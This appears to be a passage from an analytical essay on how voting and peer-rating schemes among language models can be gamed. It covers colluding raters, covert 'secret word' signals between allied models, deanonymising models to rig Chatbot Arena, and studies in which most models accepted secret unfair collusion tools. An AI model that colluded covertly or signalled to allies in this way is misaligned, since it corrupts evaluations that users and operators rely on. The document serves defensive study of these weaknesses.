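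The rule would discard most of the information that makes peer rating attractive. Every model in a group can score every answer, but few participants have paid each other. Of the 136,646 buyers in the period from which Anduin computed its ratings, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days. For 813 of those, the first such payment went to an established provider they had not paid before. New buyers have no ratings to rely on, and a new provider gets none until someone with links to other buyers has paid it. Good models that their owners offer for free would receive no payments.

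Basing trust links on checked work avoids the need for money, but it limits trust to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and programs that have to pass tests. Tenancy advice and kindness can't be checked this way, so they would produce no links. Where results can be checked, the designer could set the weights directly, without asking the models to rate each other.

The network could still use the weights from checkable tasks when it votes on other questions, on the assumption that a model good at mathematics also gives sound and honest advice. An attacker could exploit this by solving every problem correctly and lying only about the tenancy dispute. Kamvar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user sends a virus in one copy in every hundred and good files the rest of the time, and say that EigenTrust does not address it.

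## False scores and the rules that combine them

Entry costs and trusted raters limit how much voting weight an attacker can gather. The damage that weight does depends on the rule that combines the scores. A plain average lets every false score move the result. The median resists extreme scores as long as most raters are honest, so it protects against a few liars but not against a Sybil majority.

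### Four ways to misreport

Suppose five raters with equal weight score answers to the tenancy question from 0 to 10, and one of them wants an ally's answer to win. Its honest scores would be 5 for the ally and 7 for the leading rival. The rater can raise the ally's score to 10, which adds 1 point to the ally's average, or lower the rival's to 0, which takes 1.4 points off the rival's average. By doing both, it can close a gap of 2.4 points.

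A rater can also add random noise to its scores. A lazy rater does this when it guesses instead of reading the answers, and a vandal does it to make the results unreliable. The fourth method is to lie only sometimes, so that the rater still has a good reputation when the question that matters comes up.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, and the median is the middle score. A trimmed mean drops the same number of scores from each end and averages the rest. In this invented example, five honest raters would give an answer 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. Liars then replace the most generous raters and give the answer 0. The trimmed mean here drops one score from each end.

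| Liars | Scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 6, 7, 7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 6, 7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0 |

When most raters are honest, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores. A majority of liars can set it to any value. The trimmed mean in the table withstands only one liar, because it drops only one score from each end.

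The median gives weak protection when honest raters disagree. If three honest raters give 2, 5 and 9, their median is 5. Two liars who each give 10 are still a minority, but they raise the median to 9, which is within the range of honest scores.

Language models can give the same answer very different scores. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, had eight models score ten answers to an exam question on a 100-point scale. One correct answer got 19 from o4-mini and 100 from Qwen3-32B. The combined scores ranked a wrong answer above two of the five correct ones.

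Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, has each evaluator mark each answer out of 20 on five criteria, such as fabricated facts and faulty logic. It treats the five marks as a point in five-dimensional space and combines the evaluators' points with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Jo and Park added dishonest evaluators, who gave full marks to one bad answer and zero to the other nine. The eight honest evaluators won against six dishonest ones but lost to seven, even though they were still the majority.

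On the honest scores that Jo and Park print, the ordinary median of the total marks would have done better, putting two correct answers first with 66 each, against 39 for the bad one. The geometric median probably failed because it balances equal pulls towards all the points. The seven false points are identical, so they all pull in the same direction, while the eight honest points are scattered, so their pulls partly cancel out. Liars who agree perfectly can therefore outweigh a slightly larger group of honest raters whose scores vary.

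### The Proof of Quality study

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules in simulations. In Proof of Quality, a network samples a few evaluators to score each output and pays the model that wrote it according to the combined score.

Five small language models, including Llama 3.2 3B and TinyLlama, answered 200 reading-comprehension questions and summarised 200 news articles, which gave 2,000 outputs. Five even smaller evaluator models scored each output. Unlike language models judging their peers, these evaluators had a reference answer and measured how closely the output resembled it. Tian and colleagues then checked the scores against a second measure, the word overlap between the output and the same reference answer.

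Without any attackers, the mean of the five evaluators' scores correlated at 0.581 with the word-overlap measure. The median raised this to 0.748 and the trimmed mean to 0.725. Most of the improvement probably came from limiting the effect of one faulty evaluator, which tended to give good outputs low scores and had a correlation of −0.487. The best single evaluator reached 0.754, so the median did almost as well without anyone having to know which evaluator was best. The gain was much smaller for summaries, where the correlation rose from 0.514 to 0.542.

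The study then simulated the four kinds of misreporting for 5,000 rounds per setting. In each round, the simulation picked one output and three of the five evaluators. The table shows how the average payment to the answering models changed when four of the five evaluators were malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Raising scores | +39.3% | +44.9% |
| Lowering scores | −52.1% | −57.2% |
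| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Lying sometimes | −2.2% | −0.8% |

The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median, because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one.

The median did worse than the mean against raised and lowered scores. Four of the five evaluators were malicious, so every sample of three contained at least two of them, and the median could no longer exclude their scores. The mean still gave the honest evaluator's score one-third weight in the six rounds out of ten when the sample included it.

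Sampling can also give a minority of attackers control of some rounds. If two of the five evaluators are malicious, both will be among the three sampled in 30 per cent of rounds. A network that relies on the median should therefore keep attackers below half of the pool and sample enough raters to make such rounds rare.

The small changes in the bottom two rows are weak evidence about accuracy. Both attacks moved scores up and down at random, so large errors on individual outputs could cancel out in the average. A real attacker who lied only sometimes would choose when to lie and whether to raise or lower the score. The other two attacks raised or lowered the scores of every output the malicious evaluators saw, whoever wrote it, so the study does not test whether those evaluators could get an ally ranked above a better rival.

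Payment is also a poor measure of quality because the formula rewards speed. TinyLlama, the fastest model, earned 0.630 per output with an average quality of 0.205. Llama 3.2 3B earned only slightly more, 0.682, with a quality of 0.541.

### A reputation rule that rewards liars

Tian and colleagues also tested a rule that adjusts each evaluator's weight after every round, using the distance between its score and the weighted average of all the scores:

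new weight = old weight × (1 + λ(0.5 − distance / 10))

λ sets how fast the weights adjust. On the 10-point scale, an evaluator's weight rises whenever its score is within 5 points of the consensus. The rule keeps every weight between a minimum and a maximum.

Suppose three evaluators start with equal weights and λ is 0.1. An honest evaluator would give an output a score of 4, and a liar gives it 8. The table shows how their weights change in the first round.

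| Evaluators | Consensus | Honest evaluator's weight | Liar's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest, one liar | 5.3 | +3.7% | +2.3% |
| One honest, two liars | 6.7 | +2.3% | +3.7% |

A lone liar gains weight, but more slowly than the honest evaluators, while two liars gain it faster than the one honest evaluator. Even a lone liar who gave the maximum score of 10 would gain weight, because the consensus would be 6, only 4 points from the liar's score.

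If the evaluators keep giving these scores, all three weights grow until they reach the maximum, where they are equal again. Tian and colleagues saw this happen in their simulations. When four malicious evaluators lowered their scores, payments fell by 52.2 per cent under the adjusted weights, almost exactly as much as under the plain mean.

Lowering the threshold from 5 points to 2 would make the lone liar lose weight. The two liars would still gain weight because they would be only 1.3 points from the consensus, and the honest evaluator, at 2.7 points, would now lose weight. A stricter threshold strengthens whichever side already has the majority.

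### Weights learned from outside feedback

A group can avoid this problem if its weights depend on feedback from outside. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested teams of five small models, three of which had instructions to mislead the others. After each question, a stronger model outside the team, GPT-4o mini, gave the team's final answer a reward between −1 and 1. For some tasks it could compare the answer with a reference solution. In the main experiments it also read the team's conversation and estimated how much each member had contributed.

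new weight = old weight × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

If a member with a weight of 0.5 contributed 40 per cent of a wrong answer, a reward of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1 reduce its weight to 0.48, even if it agreed with the team.

The method helped in several tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a team of Qwen2.5 models answered 75.5 per cent correctly when the coordinating model was given the weights, and 65 per cent when it was not. But Ebrahimi and colleagues report that simple majority voting did better than their method on GSM8K, even though three of the five members were adversaries. Some of the adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they were probably easier to defend against than a real attacker would be.

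On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, the weighted team's accuracy stayed near 31 per cent whether it had one adversary or four. Teams without weights never scored above 24 per cent. The weights made the team less sensitive to the number of adversaries, but its accuracy was only slightly above the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

The weights depend on how well the outside judge scores each member's contribution. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent. GPT-4o mini also often rewarded faulty code, even when given a reference solution and tests. In one multiple-choice example, a member that had argued for the wrong final answer throughout kept the highest weight in the team because the judge rated its contribution as average.

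Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a better judge could simply answer the question itself. The method makes most sense when checking an answer is easier than finding one, or when feedback, such as the outcome of the tenancy dispute, arrives later.

### When false scores agree

Colluders can exploit the common habit of treating agreement among raters as a sign of accuracy, as Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*. In their CoEvalChain system, people or organisations run a benchmark on a language model and report its score. The system drops reports that are far from the median compared with the typical spread, and averages the rest.

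One experiment started with 100 reports of InternLM-3-8B's score on MMLU, which averaged 71.90 per cent, and replaced some of them with copies of a single inflated score. Replacing ten reports raised the combined result to 72.70, which put the model ahead of Qwen2.5-7B at 72.46. When half the reports were replaced, the filter kept all 50 false ones and only ten honest ones, raising the false share from 50 to 83.3 per cent.

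The 95 per cent confidence interval also narrowed as the result moved further from the honest average. The interval narrows when the scores vary less, whether or not they are right. For example, honest scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 have a mean of 5 and, by the usual formula, an interval of about 1.4 points on either side. If four colluders give 9 and one honest rater gives 7, the mean is 8.6 and the interval shrinks to about 0.8 points on either side. A user who looked only at the intervals would trust the second result more.

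CoEvalChain also pays evaluators more the closer their reports are to the median, so colluders who move the median increase their own payments. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking submitted results in a way that doesn't depend on whether they agree with each other. Someone can check a benchmark result by rerunning the model, but a rerun cannot show whether the model's tenancy advice is good.

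### Clipping and copying in Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays computers called miners for AI services. Other participants, called validators, score the miners. A validator's voting weight is its stake, the amount of the network's currency behind it. An owner who splits a stake among a hundred Sybil validators gets no extra weight, but can gain weight by buying more currency.

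Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes how the network combines the scores. For each miner, the network finds the highest score backed by validators who together hold at least half of the total stake, and it lowers any higher scores to that level. In this invented example, four validators score the same miner.

| Validator's stake | Score | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
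| 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Only 30 per cent of the stake supports a score of 0.6 or more, but 60 per cent supports 0.3, so the limit is 0.3. The miner's total, which is the sum of each score multiplied by the validator's stake, drops from 0.38 to 0.26. The network can also reduce the earnings of validators whose scores exceeded the limit.

The rule limits high scores but leaves low ones unchanged. If the smallest validator lowered its score from 0.9 to 0, the limit would stay at 0.3 but the miner's total would fall from 0.26 to 0.23. Bittensor is right that a minority cannot lower the consensus score in this way, but the minority can still reduce a rival's share of the payments. In doing so, the validator gives up what it would have earned from backing a successful miner.

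Clipping protects the network only if honest participants hold most of the stake and attackers do not earn enough for their stake to outgrow everyone else's. Bittensor simulated a network of 512 participants in which honest ones held 60 per cent of the stake and attackers could score each other as they liked. When validators' scores varied little, honest participants kept their 60 per cent as long as honest validators gave at least 60 per cent of their scores to honest miners. With more variation, the requirement rose to 67 and then 73 per cent. This means that *p*, as defined earlier, could be no higher than 40, 33 or 27 per cent. The five mediocre Sybils in the earlier example received 45 per cent of the honest models' trust, above all three limits.

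Validators also have a reason to copy each other. The guide for validators, also titled Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, explains that the network rewards evaluations that predict where other validators' evaluations will converge. If the scores are public, the easiest way to predict this is to copy the current consensus without evaluating any miners. Copying also weakens the median, because if one validator tests the miners and four copy its scores, the median of the five scores is just the first validator's score.

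One remedy for copying is *commit–reveal*, which CoEvalChain also uses. Each rater first publishes a code computed from its score and a secret random number, then later reveals both so the system can check them against the code. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* offers subnetwork owners a tool for choosing how long to hide the scores, and refers to a working paper on increasing the penalty for copying. Hiding scores makes copies of old scores less accurate only if the miners' quality changes in the meantime. It also does nothing against colluders who agree on their scores beforehand.

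### What fault-tolerant groups assume

Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way. Classical methods let the others agree as long as fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of language models sometimes failed to agree even below that limit, and that classical filters restored agreement when every model could communicate with every other.

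Some recent designs appear to tolerate far more attackers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CP-WBFT, which gives more confident models more influence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each model scores the answers it receives and ignores some of the worst. The table compares these two designs with DecentLLMs and Fortytwo.

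| Design | Byzantine members in the test | What they did | What the attacker must not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecentLLMs | Up to 7 of 15 evaluators | Gave one bad answer full marks and the rest zero | Half or more of the evaluators |
| CP-WBFT | 6 of 7 | Answered as well as a weaker model could | Any member's report of its confidence |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 1 to 3 of 7 | Repeated a weak model's answers and claimed certainty | More than three of a member's contacts |
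| Fortytwo | 30% in the main reported result | Ranked answers at random or adversarially | Enough reputation to decide the final ranking |

The six Byzantine members in the CP-WBFT test were not attackers. In one version, they were copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside one GPT-4o mini, and all seven tried to answer correctly. For each task, Zheng and colleagues chose ten problems that stronger models usually solved and weaker ones often failed.

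CP-WBFT picks the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break ties. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, six models answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, so 6 wins. This works if wrong models report low confidence, but a single dishonest model can win by claiming complete certainty. A second version measures confidence from the model's internal activity instead of using the confidence it states. That may help in a closed panel, but in an open network the owner of each computer could still report any number.

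Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT with one such liar in a group of seven models, each connected to every other. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the majority of the honest models was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under Self-Anchored Consensus.

Self-Anchored Consensus ignores the confidence that other models report. In each of six rounds, a model scores its own answer and the answers it receives. It drops up to three that score lower than its own, then uses the rest to revise its answer. The method assumes that no model has more than three bad contacts, which an owner with three accounts could break by opening a fourth. It also assumes that the models can recognise a good answer. A convincing false answer survives the filter, and an overconfident model may drop correct answers and keep its own mistake.

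Lee and colleagues also tested four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with three attackers on mathematics contest problems. The four copies solved every problem on their own, but after six rounds of discussion with the attackers, their accuracy fell to 93 per cent with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10 per cent with CP-WBFT. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage, but the models would have done better working alone. The attackers only repeated a weak model's answers, so the test does not show how well the method would work against answers written to persuade.

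In Fortytwo's test, some nodes gave random or adversarial rankings. Larin and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 70 per cent with up to 30 per cent malicious nodes. They argue that reputations let the network tolerate more malicious nodes than the classical limit of one third, but this result doesn't show that, because 30 per cent is below the limit. If the test used GPQA Diamond, as their ablation experiment did, an accuracy of 70 per cent would be about 15 points below normal and barely above the 68.69 per cent they report for a majority vote without attackers.

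They do not say whether the malicious nodes cooperated, how much reputation they had at the start or whether the collusion penalty was active. Cooperation can change which answer wins. Suppose all nodes count equally, 30 per cent are malicious, and honest nodes choose the right answer over a wrong one 70 per cent of the time. If the malicious nodes choose between the two at random, the right answer gets 64 per cent of the votes. If they all vote for the wrong answer, the right one gets 49 per cent.

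## Favouring one's own kind when ratings are anonymous

Hiding the models' names makes it harder for colluders to find their allies' answers but does not prevent all favouritism. A model may favour its own style, or that of related models, without any plan to do so. Even fair raters can vote alike because they make the same mistakes, so a large group may contain only two or three independent opinions.

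### A secret word in EigenBench

Hiding names stops a rater from following a simple instruction such as "always give node 17 full marks". It also keeps a famous developer's name from influencing the scores. But raters can still see the wording, length, layout and content of each answer, and colluders can use any of these to signal which answers are theirs.

Chang and colleagues tested a simple signal, a secret word. They named the experiment after the "greenbeard effect", the idea in biology of a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and makes them help others who have it. All the participants ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, and only their instructions differed. Three had ordinary neutral, corporate and Taoist personas. Chang and colleagues then added one to five identical personas, instructed to use the word "plebeian" in their responses and to prefer responses that contained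 it.

The colluders' average score rose quickly as their number grew. Chang and colleagues rescaled the scores of the three ordinary personas as a group before plotting them. Those plotted scores barely moved, even when the colluders outnumbered the personas five to three, and the paper describes the original models as "relatively unaffected". But suppose the three personas begin with 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the weight, and colluders then take 80 per cent of the total. The three now hold 8, 7 and 5 per cent, but rescaling those shares to add up to 100 gives 40, 35 and 25 again. The plot therefore shows that the colluders hardly changed how the ordinary personas compared with each other, but not how much weight those personas lost, which is what matters in a vote.

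The colluders also did not always follow the instruction to prefer each other's responses, which kept *q* in the earlier formula, *p* / (*p* + *q*), higher than the attacker wanted. Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would make the colluders dominate the ranking once they were in the majority. The experiment had no comparison group of identical personas without a secret word. Copies with the same instructions may favour each other's responses anyway, so the secret word may not explain the whole rise.

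An operator could find a word as odd as "plebeian" by looking for words that a few models use far more often than the rest. Colluders could choose a less visible signal, such as always mentioning the deadline before the deposit in tenancy advice, which half of all honest answers might also do. One such habit wouldn't be enough to identify a colluder, but if colluders agree on ten unrelated habits, each equally common, an honest answer would show all ten only about once in a thousand times.

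### Identifying anonymous models on a leaderboard

Voters can also identify models that do not deliberately signal their identity. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (ICML 2025) describes an attack on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses. The attacker works out whether a chosen model wrote one of the two responses, then votes for or against that model.

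The easiest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it. In tests on seven models, the question "Who are you?" revealed the model's name or developer more than 90 per cent of the time. Chatbot Arena discards votes on conversations in which a model reveals its identity, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) still used the question to link 64 unreleased models on the site to ten developers.

The second method identifies a model from its responses, without needing its name. For each question, the ICML study collected 50 responses from the target model and 50 from other models, and trained a simple program to tell them apart by the words they used. With well-chosen questions, the program was right more than 95 per cent of the time for most of the 22 models. Using only the length of the response, it was right between 63 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

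Half the responses in these tests came from the target, but on a real site the target might write one in 20. Among 1,000 responses, a program with 95 per cent accuracy would then flag about 48 of the target's 50 and about 48 of the other 950, so half the responses it flagged would not be the target's.

The ICML study allowed for this error rate when it simulated the attack on past votes. Moving one model from second place to first took about 700 votes, and moving another from fifth to first took about 3,100. The site picks the models at random, so the attacker had to submit 45,000 questions in the first case and 206,000 in the second to get enough chances to vote. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard, and they worked with the researchers on defences such as logins and limits on how fast users can vote.

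A rater in a group of language models usually cannot choose the question, but its task is easier in other ways. It may see most of the answers in every round, so it does not have to wait for its ally to appear. It only has to tell allies from everyone else, and its owner can design the signal that marks them. Limiting the number of votes per rater would not help much, because the system needs each rater to judge many answers.

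### Whether models recognise their own writing

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting early findings on whether a model can recognise its own text without an agreed signal. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to distinguish their own text from that of other models and people, and that this ability correlated with a preference for their own responses. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent recognition. The models they tested picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it.

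*Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Always answering no would have been right 90 per cent of the time, and most of the models did worse than that. The models also did little better than chance at identifying which of the ten had written a text.

A model may react differently to its own text even if it cannot identify that text as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) had five models read responses written by each of the five, and measured how uncertain each model was about what would come next. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own responses. In a comparison across model sizes, this effect was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and largest at about 70 billion. If judges give higher ratings to text they find predictable, larger models could favour their own answers even when they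 cannot identify them.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, examined cases in which a judge model had answered a reading question wrongly and a competitor correctly. Judges were more likely to pick their own wrong answer if they identified it as their own when asked separately, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference, because a judge may guess that it wrote an answer because it finds the answer convincing.

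Predictability probably doesn't fully explain why model judges favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judges. On a scale where 1 means no favouritism, the judges still scored 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. The programming score was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognised as their own.

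### Separating bias from good judgement

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. If the questions have known answers, a researcher can compare how often a model picks its own answer with how often it should. In Mahbub and Feng's reading test, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73 per cent of comparisons but should have done so in 66 per cent. The weaker models in the test underrated their own answers.

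The extra 7 points may still not be favouritism. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, whoever wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40 per cent of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 36 per cent of the time, only the 4-point difference is due to authorship.

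Over 37,448 comparisons, this check removed about 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5 per cent of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Some larger models kept a clear bias. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 62 per cent of the time, 19.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 65.4 per cent and the difference was 23.3 points. These two results rest on only 50 and 58 questions respectively. On news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models'.

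Weak judging harms a voting system as much as bias does, but it needs a different remedy. If a rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, barring it from rating its own answers will not improve its other ratings.

### Favouring related models

Raters may also favour models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of openly available models compare responses from all four, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge rated its own responses. The table shows how often each family's responses won, with ties counted as half a win. The last column is in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

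| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Average with the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same family, and found that the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased towards their own families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62 per cent and the other families' responses an average of 46 per cent, while the Yi judge gave Yi slightly less than it gave the others. These gaps are misleading as measures of bias because, across all the judges, Qwen's responses did best and Yi's did worst.

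Two people rated some of the same pairs without knowing which models had written them. On the pairs where they agreed, controlling for their verdicts did not reduce the favouritism. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it per word, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues calculate that the choice of judges changed the outcome of 18.5 per cent of comparisons, relative to a panel balanced between the families.

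Other studies suggest that the pattern depends on the models and the task. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that work with both images and text, models based on Qwen favoured each other in nine of twelve combinations.

Models can also be related without sharing a family name, because many developers train their models on text that other companies' models wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text from the judges' relatives. The average score for this favouritism was 8.9 per cent when the judge and the model that wrote the text belonged to the same series, and 2.8 per cent when they belonged to different series in one family. A developer could exploit this by training its model on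 text from whichever models hold the most voting weight.

A ban on self-ratings, like the one Larin and colleagues use in Fortytwo, does not prevent nodes from favouring others that run the same model. In their test group, 17 nodes ran gpt-oss-120b, and each could still judge answers from the other 16.

### Rewriting answers to hide their authors

If recognition depends on style, rewriting the answers might remove it. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. In a check of 500 examples, people found the changed answers as good as the originals. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. Rewriting programs in a different style without changing what they did had a similar effect.

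Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough rewrite, in which the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. This increased self-recognition and harmful self-preference instead of reducing them. Their explanation is that when the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with, so a judge that got the question wrong chooses the wrong answer.

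Swapping the explanations, so that the competitor's correct choice came with reasoning the judge had written, made the three stronger models more willing to accept that choice. Style therefore influences the stronger judges, but rewording answers to remove it cannot hide the judges' shared beliefs.

These tests do not show what would happen if a neutral model rewrote every answer before the vote. Rewriting would probably remove the word "plebeian", but not a signal based on which points an answer covers or in what order. Raters related to the rewriting model might also find all the answers familiar, whichever model first wrote them.

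Rewriting can also introduce errors. In tenancy law, a "lease" and a "licence" give the occupier different rights, but a model might swap one word for the other. A designer who needs exact wording could show raters the rewritten answers and send the user the original version of the winner, but the raters would then be judging a text that the user never sees.

### Whether models choose to collude

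An attacker can instruct its own models to collude, but other people's models would have to agree. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models accept an offer to collude in two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a game about a shared orchard. One player could choose a partner and share either a private message channel or secret strategic hints. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others, and models could refuse without penalty.

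Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the private channel and the hints, at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools in neutral words, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent. Several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also accepted the tools under neutral wording.

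Refusal is weak evidence that a model would not collude. Claude also refused two fair tools open to every player, so its refusals in this test may not have been about fairness. Still, one unwilling partner was enough to stop an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hints, but it nearly always partnered with Claude when making its own offers, and only 3 per cent of those led to an alliance.

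When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling the models to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time, though it still always accepted the private channel. The openly available models accepted as often as before. In full games between four small models, partners given the tools worked together and gained a lasting lead over the other players.

The study suggests that an attacker could recruit other people's models by offering an alliance in harmless-sounding terms, particularly in a network that rewards its raters for winning. It does not show that models asked to judge tenancy advice would invent a secret word on their own, because the players in the study were in a game that rewarded them for beating each other, and they were given a ready-made way to cheat.

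### The same mistakes without an attacker

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than a panel of weaker ones.

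Kim and colleagues also had single models judge the others without an answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes. They underrated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. In a peer-rating system, an unusually good model could lose voting weight for correctly answering questions that the others get wrong, even though its vote is most useful on those questions.

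*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models failed a question, 87 per cent of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

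Choosing models from different families helps less than we might expect. Suppose that two raters each accept a false claim with probability *e*, and that their errors have a correlation of *r*. The chance that both accept it is

*e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

If each rater's error rate *e* is 20 per cent, both raters accept 4 per cent of false claims when their errors are independent and 9.8 per cent when the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.36. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces the 9.8 per cent to 8.2 per cent. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but lowering *e* to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

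Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 openly available models. They used simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A designer may do better to choose a more accurate rater from the same family than a weaker one from a different family.

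### How many independent raters a group contains

The effective number of independent raters puts a figure on this problem. If *n* raters make errors of similar size and each pair of raters has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* times the variance of one rater's error. For independent raters it would be 1 / *n*. The group is therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

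independent raters. The table applies this formula to groups of different sizes.

| Raters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 17 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 36 | 36 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The effective number of raters can never exceed 1 / *r*, however many join. With a correlation of 0.4, a thousand raters are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

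Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By a similar estimate, ten human opinions on the same kinds of questions were equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

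On the main set of questions, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72 per cent of the time, almost exactly matching the best single model. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Neither weighting method solved the problem. Weighting each model by its accuracy on questions with known answers raised the result from 72 to 72.2 per cent. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone lowered it to 70.7 per cent, probably because it treated agreement on shared errors as a sign of accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46 and made the panel less accurate.

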